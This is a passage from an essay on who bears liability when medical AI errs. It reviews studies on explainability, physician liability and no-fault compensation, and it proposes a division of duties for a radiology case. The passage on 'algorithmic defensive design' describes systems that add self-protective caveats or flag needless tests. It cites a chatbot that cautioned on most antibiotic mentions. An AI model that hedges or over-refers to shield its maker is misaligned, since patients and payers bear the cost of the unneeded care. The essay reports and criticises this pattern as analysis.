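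Wei and colleagues conclude that manufacturers should want explainable systems, because explanations move responsibility to the doctor. This seems to conflict with Mello's suggestion that opacity protects companies from lawsuits. Both could be true, because an explanation gives the developer a better argument that the doctor should have noticed the mistake. Wei and colleagues would make the manufacturer liable if the explanation was misleading and a diligent doctor could not have known this.

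Liability can also depend on workload. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (Xiao, 2026) models a platform that chooses how to share liability and how many staff to employ. In the model, these choices affect congestion through how physicians respond to them. For example, if a hospital makes its radiologists liable for checking every AI output without hiring more of them, it will get either longer queues or quicker checks.

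### How liability changes what developers build

A rule can influence developers even when it applies to someone else. A recent US rule makes health care providers responsible when their reliance on an algorithm that is less accurate for some groups of patients contributes to a wrong decision. *Algorithm Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) models how this rule affects physicians' willingness to use AI and developers' choices about accuracy for each group. The rule might lead developers to improve products that hospitals are afraid to buy, but it might also lead physicians to stop using AI.

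*Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) considers AI that acts as a doctor and finds that the best liability rule depends on what the medical record can show. If the record separates the AI's errors from the natural course of the disease and from the patient's failure to follow advice, making the AI's owner pay for those errors works well. Otherwise, there may be no rule that gives everyone the right incentives.

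Suppose an AI prescribes a drug, the patient gets worse, and nobody knows whether the patient took it. A company that had to pay whenever a patient got worse would be more careful, but it would also pay for patients who had ignored the AI's advice. Chan describes this as insuring the patient's hidden action. The worry seems less serious for a missed cancer, since hardly anyone would neglect a tumour in the hope of compensation. Chan finds that the best rule depends on the record, and might be negligence, strict liability, no liability, or one of several others.

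The developer may also design the record. Chan calls the resulting problem "algorithmic defensive design". For example, the developer of the radiologist's system could add "consider biopsy if clinically indicated" to every "benign" result. This would help the developer in court without giving the radiologist any information about his patient.

An experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits gives some idea of how defensive design might affect care. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave randomly chosen patients at a Chinese public hospital access to a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot attached cautions to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it, but offering access still reduced the share of visits that led to a prescription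 by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and increased the share that included a test by 2.7 points, from 23%.

Chen and colleagues attribute this pattern to developers' fear of liability, since a harmful drug recommendation could lead to a lawsuit, while patients and the health system pay for an unnecessary test. They note that OpenAI's published guidelines at the time included protecting the company from legal harm as an aim. But they varied access to the chatbot, not the developer's liability, so their experiment cannot confirm this explanation. Warnings about antibiotics could also reflect medical caution, since a careful doctor might give them too.

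The same concern applies to the radiologist's system. If its developer had to pay for every missed cancer but not for needless biopsies, it could save money by making the system flag many more scans. The hospital would then have to count false alarms as well as missed cancers, or patients might undergo needless operations.

### Compensation without fault

A no-fault scheme pays injured people whether or not anyone was careless. New Zealand compensates many medical injuries this way. Chan treats no-fault schemes as one way to change who funds compensation for harm caused by AI.

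Under a no-fault compensation scheme, the family of the radiologist's patient would not have to prove that the developer's design was defective or that the radiologist fell below the standard of care. The radiologist could explain his decisions without helping the family to sue him. The scheme would fill the compensation gap even if nobody deserved blame.

The fund's cost would depend on how often the system erred and how much harm followed. Suppose again that the system misses 50 cancers in 10,000 "benign" results, that the delay seriously harms 10 of these patients, and that the fund pays them an average of $300,000 each. The fund would need $3 million, or $300 for every "benign" result, which could be more than the scan cost. If the developer paid this as a levy and then halved the number of patients harmed, the levy would fall to $150 per result. A flat levy on all developers would give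 that developer much less reason to improve the system.

But a levy only on AI could make patients less safe. In the earlier invented example, the AI missed 5 cancers in 100 and the radiologist alone missed 15. If missed cancers cost the hospital more when AI was involved, it might go back to using the radiologist alone. A fund covering all missed cancers would avoid this, and nobody would have to decide whether the software or the radiologist had caused a particular miss.

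However, a family can receive money from a fund without learning why the patient died, and the hospital could consider the death settled because someone else has paid. Payment should therefore come with a duty to investigate.

### Who would do what in the radiologist's case?

The following allocation combines parts of these proposals. The hospital and the developer would have to agree to it before the first scan.

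| Task | Who does it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Know the error rates | Developer, hospital and radiologist | The developer measures them for different groups of patients before sale. The hospital measures them for its own patients and tells its radiologists how often disagreements turn out to be cancer. |
| Monitor the system | Hospital, with the developer | The hospital follows up disagreements and counts missed cancers and false alarms. The developer combines results from all its customers. |
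| Tell the patient or family | Radiologist and medical director | The radiologist explains his own decision. The medical director reports what the investigation found, including the developer's part. |
| Pay | Hospital first, then developer | The hospital pays without waiting for anyone to prove fault. The developer reimburses an agreed share, and no indemnity clause can cancel this. |
| Correct the system | Developer | The developer investigates, retrains if necessary and warns other hospitals. The hospital changes its rules on biopsies in the meantime. |

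Lang and colleagues assign responsibility for the anticipatory gap to developers, but the hospital has to share it, because only the hospital can see what happens when its own radiologists disagree with the system. Smaller hospitals may need help, since they could take years to collect enough cases.

The hospital pays first because the family can find it easily. Claims against manufacturers can be slow and expensive. Wei and colleagues cite a study that found only 547 litigated product liability cases in 25 European countries between 2000 and 2016. It is harder to decide how much the developer should reimburse the hospital. A large developer could force a small hospital to accept a tiny share, so the law might have to set a minimum. A public no-fault fund could replace this part of the arrangement.

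The allocation would close most of the retrospective accountability gap, because the family would know who owed them an explanation and who would pay. It would narrow the corrective gap, although retraining might not remove the underlying mistake. It would also narrow the anticipatory gap. If the hospital had told the radiologist that one in 20 such disagreements was cancer, he would probably have recommended a biopsy, and the patient might have lived.

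Some errors would still occur, including missed tumours that neither the system nor the radiologist flagged. The explanatory gap for the system's output would also remain. If everyone listed in the table did their job and a patient still died, there might be nobody to blame, and the medical director would have to tell the family that.
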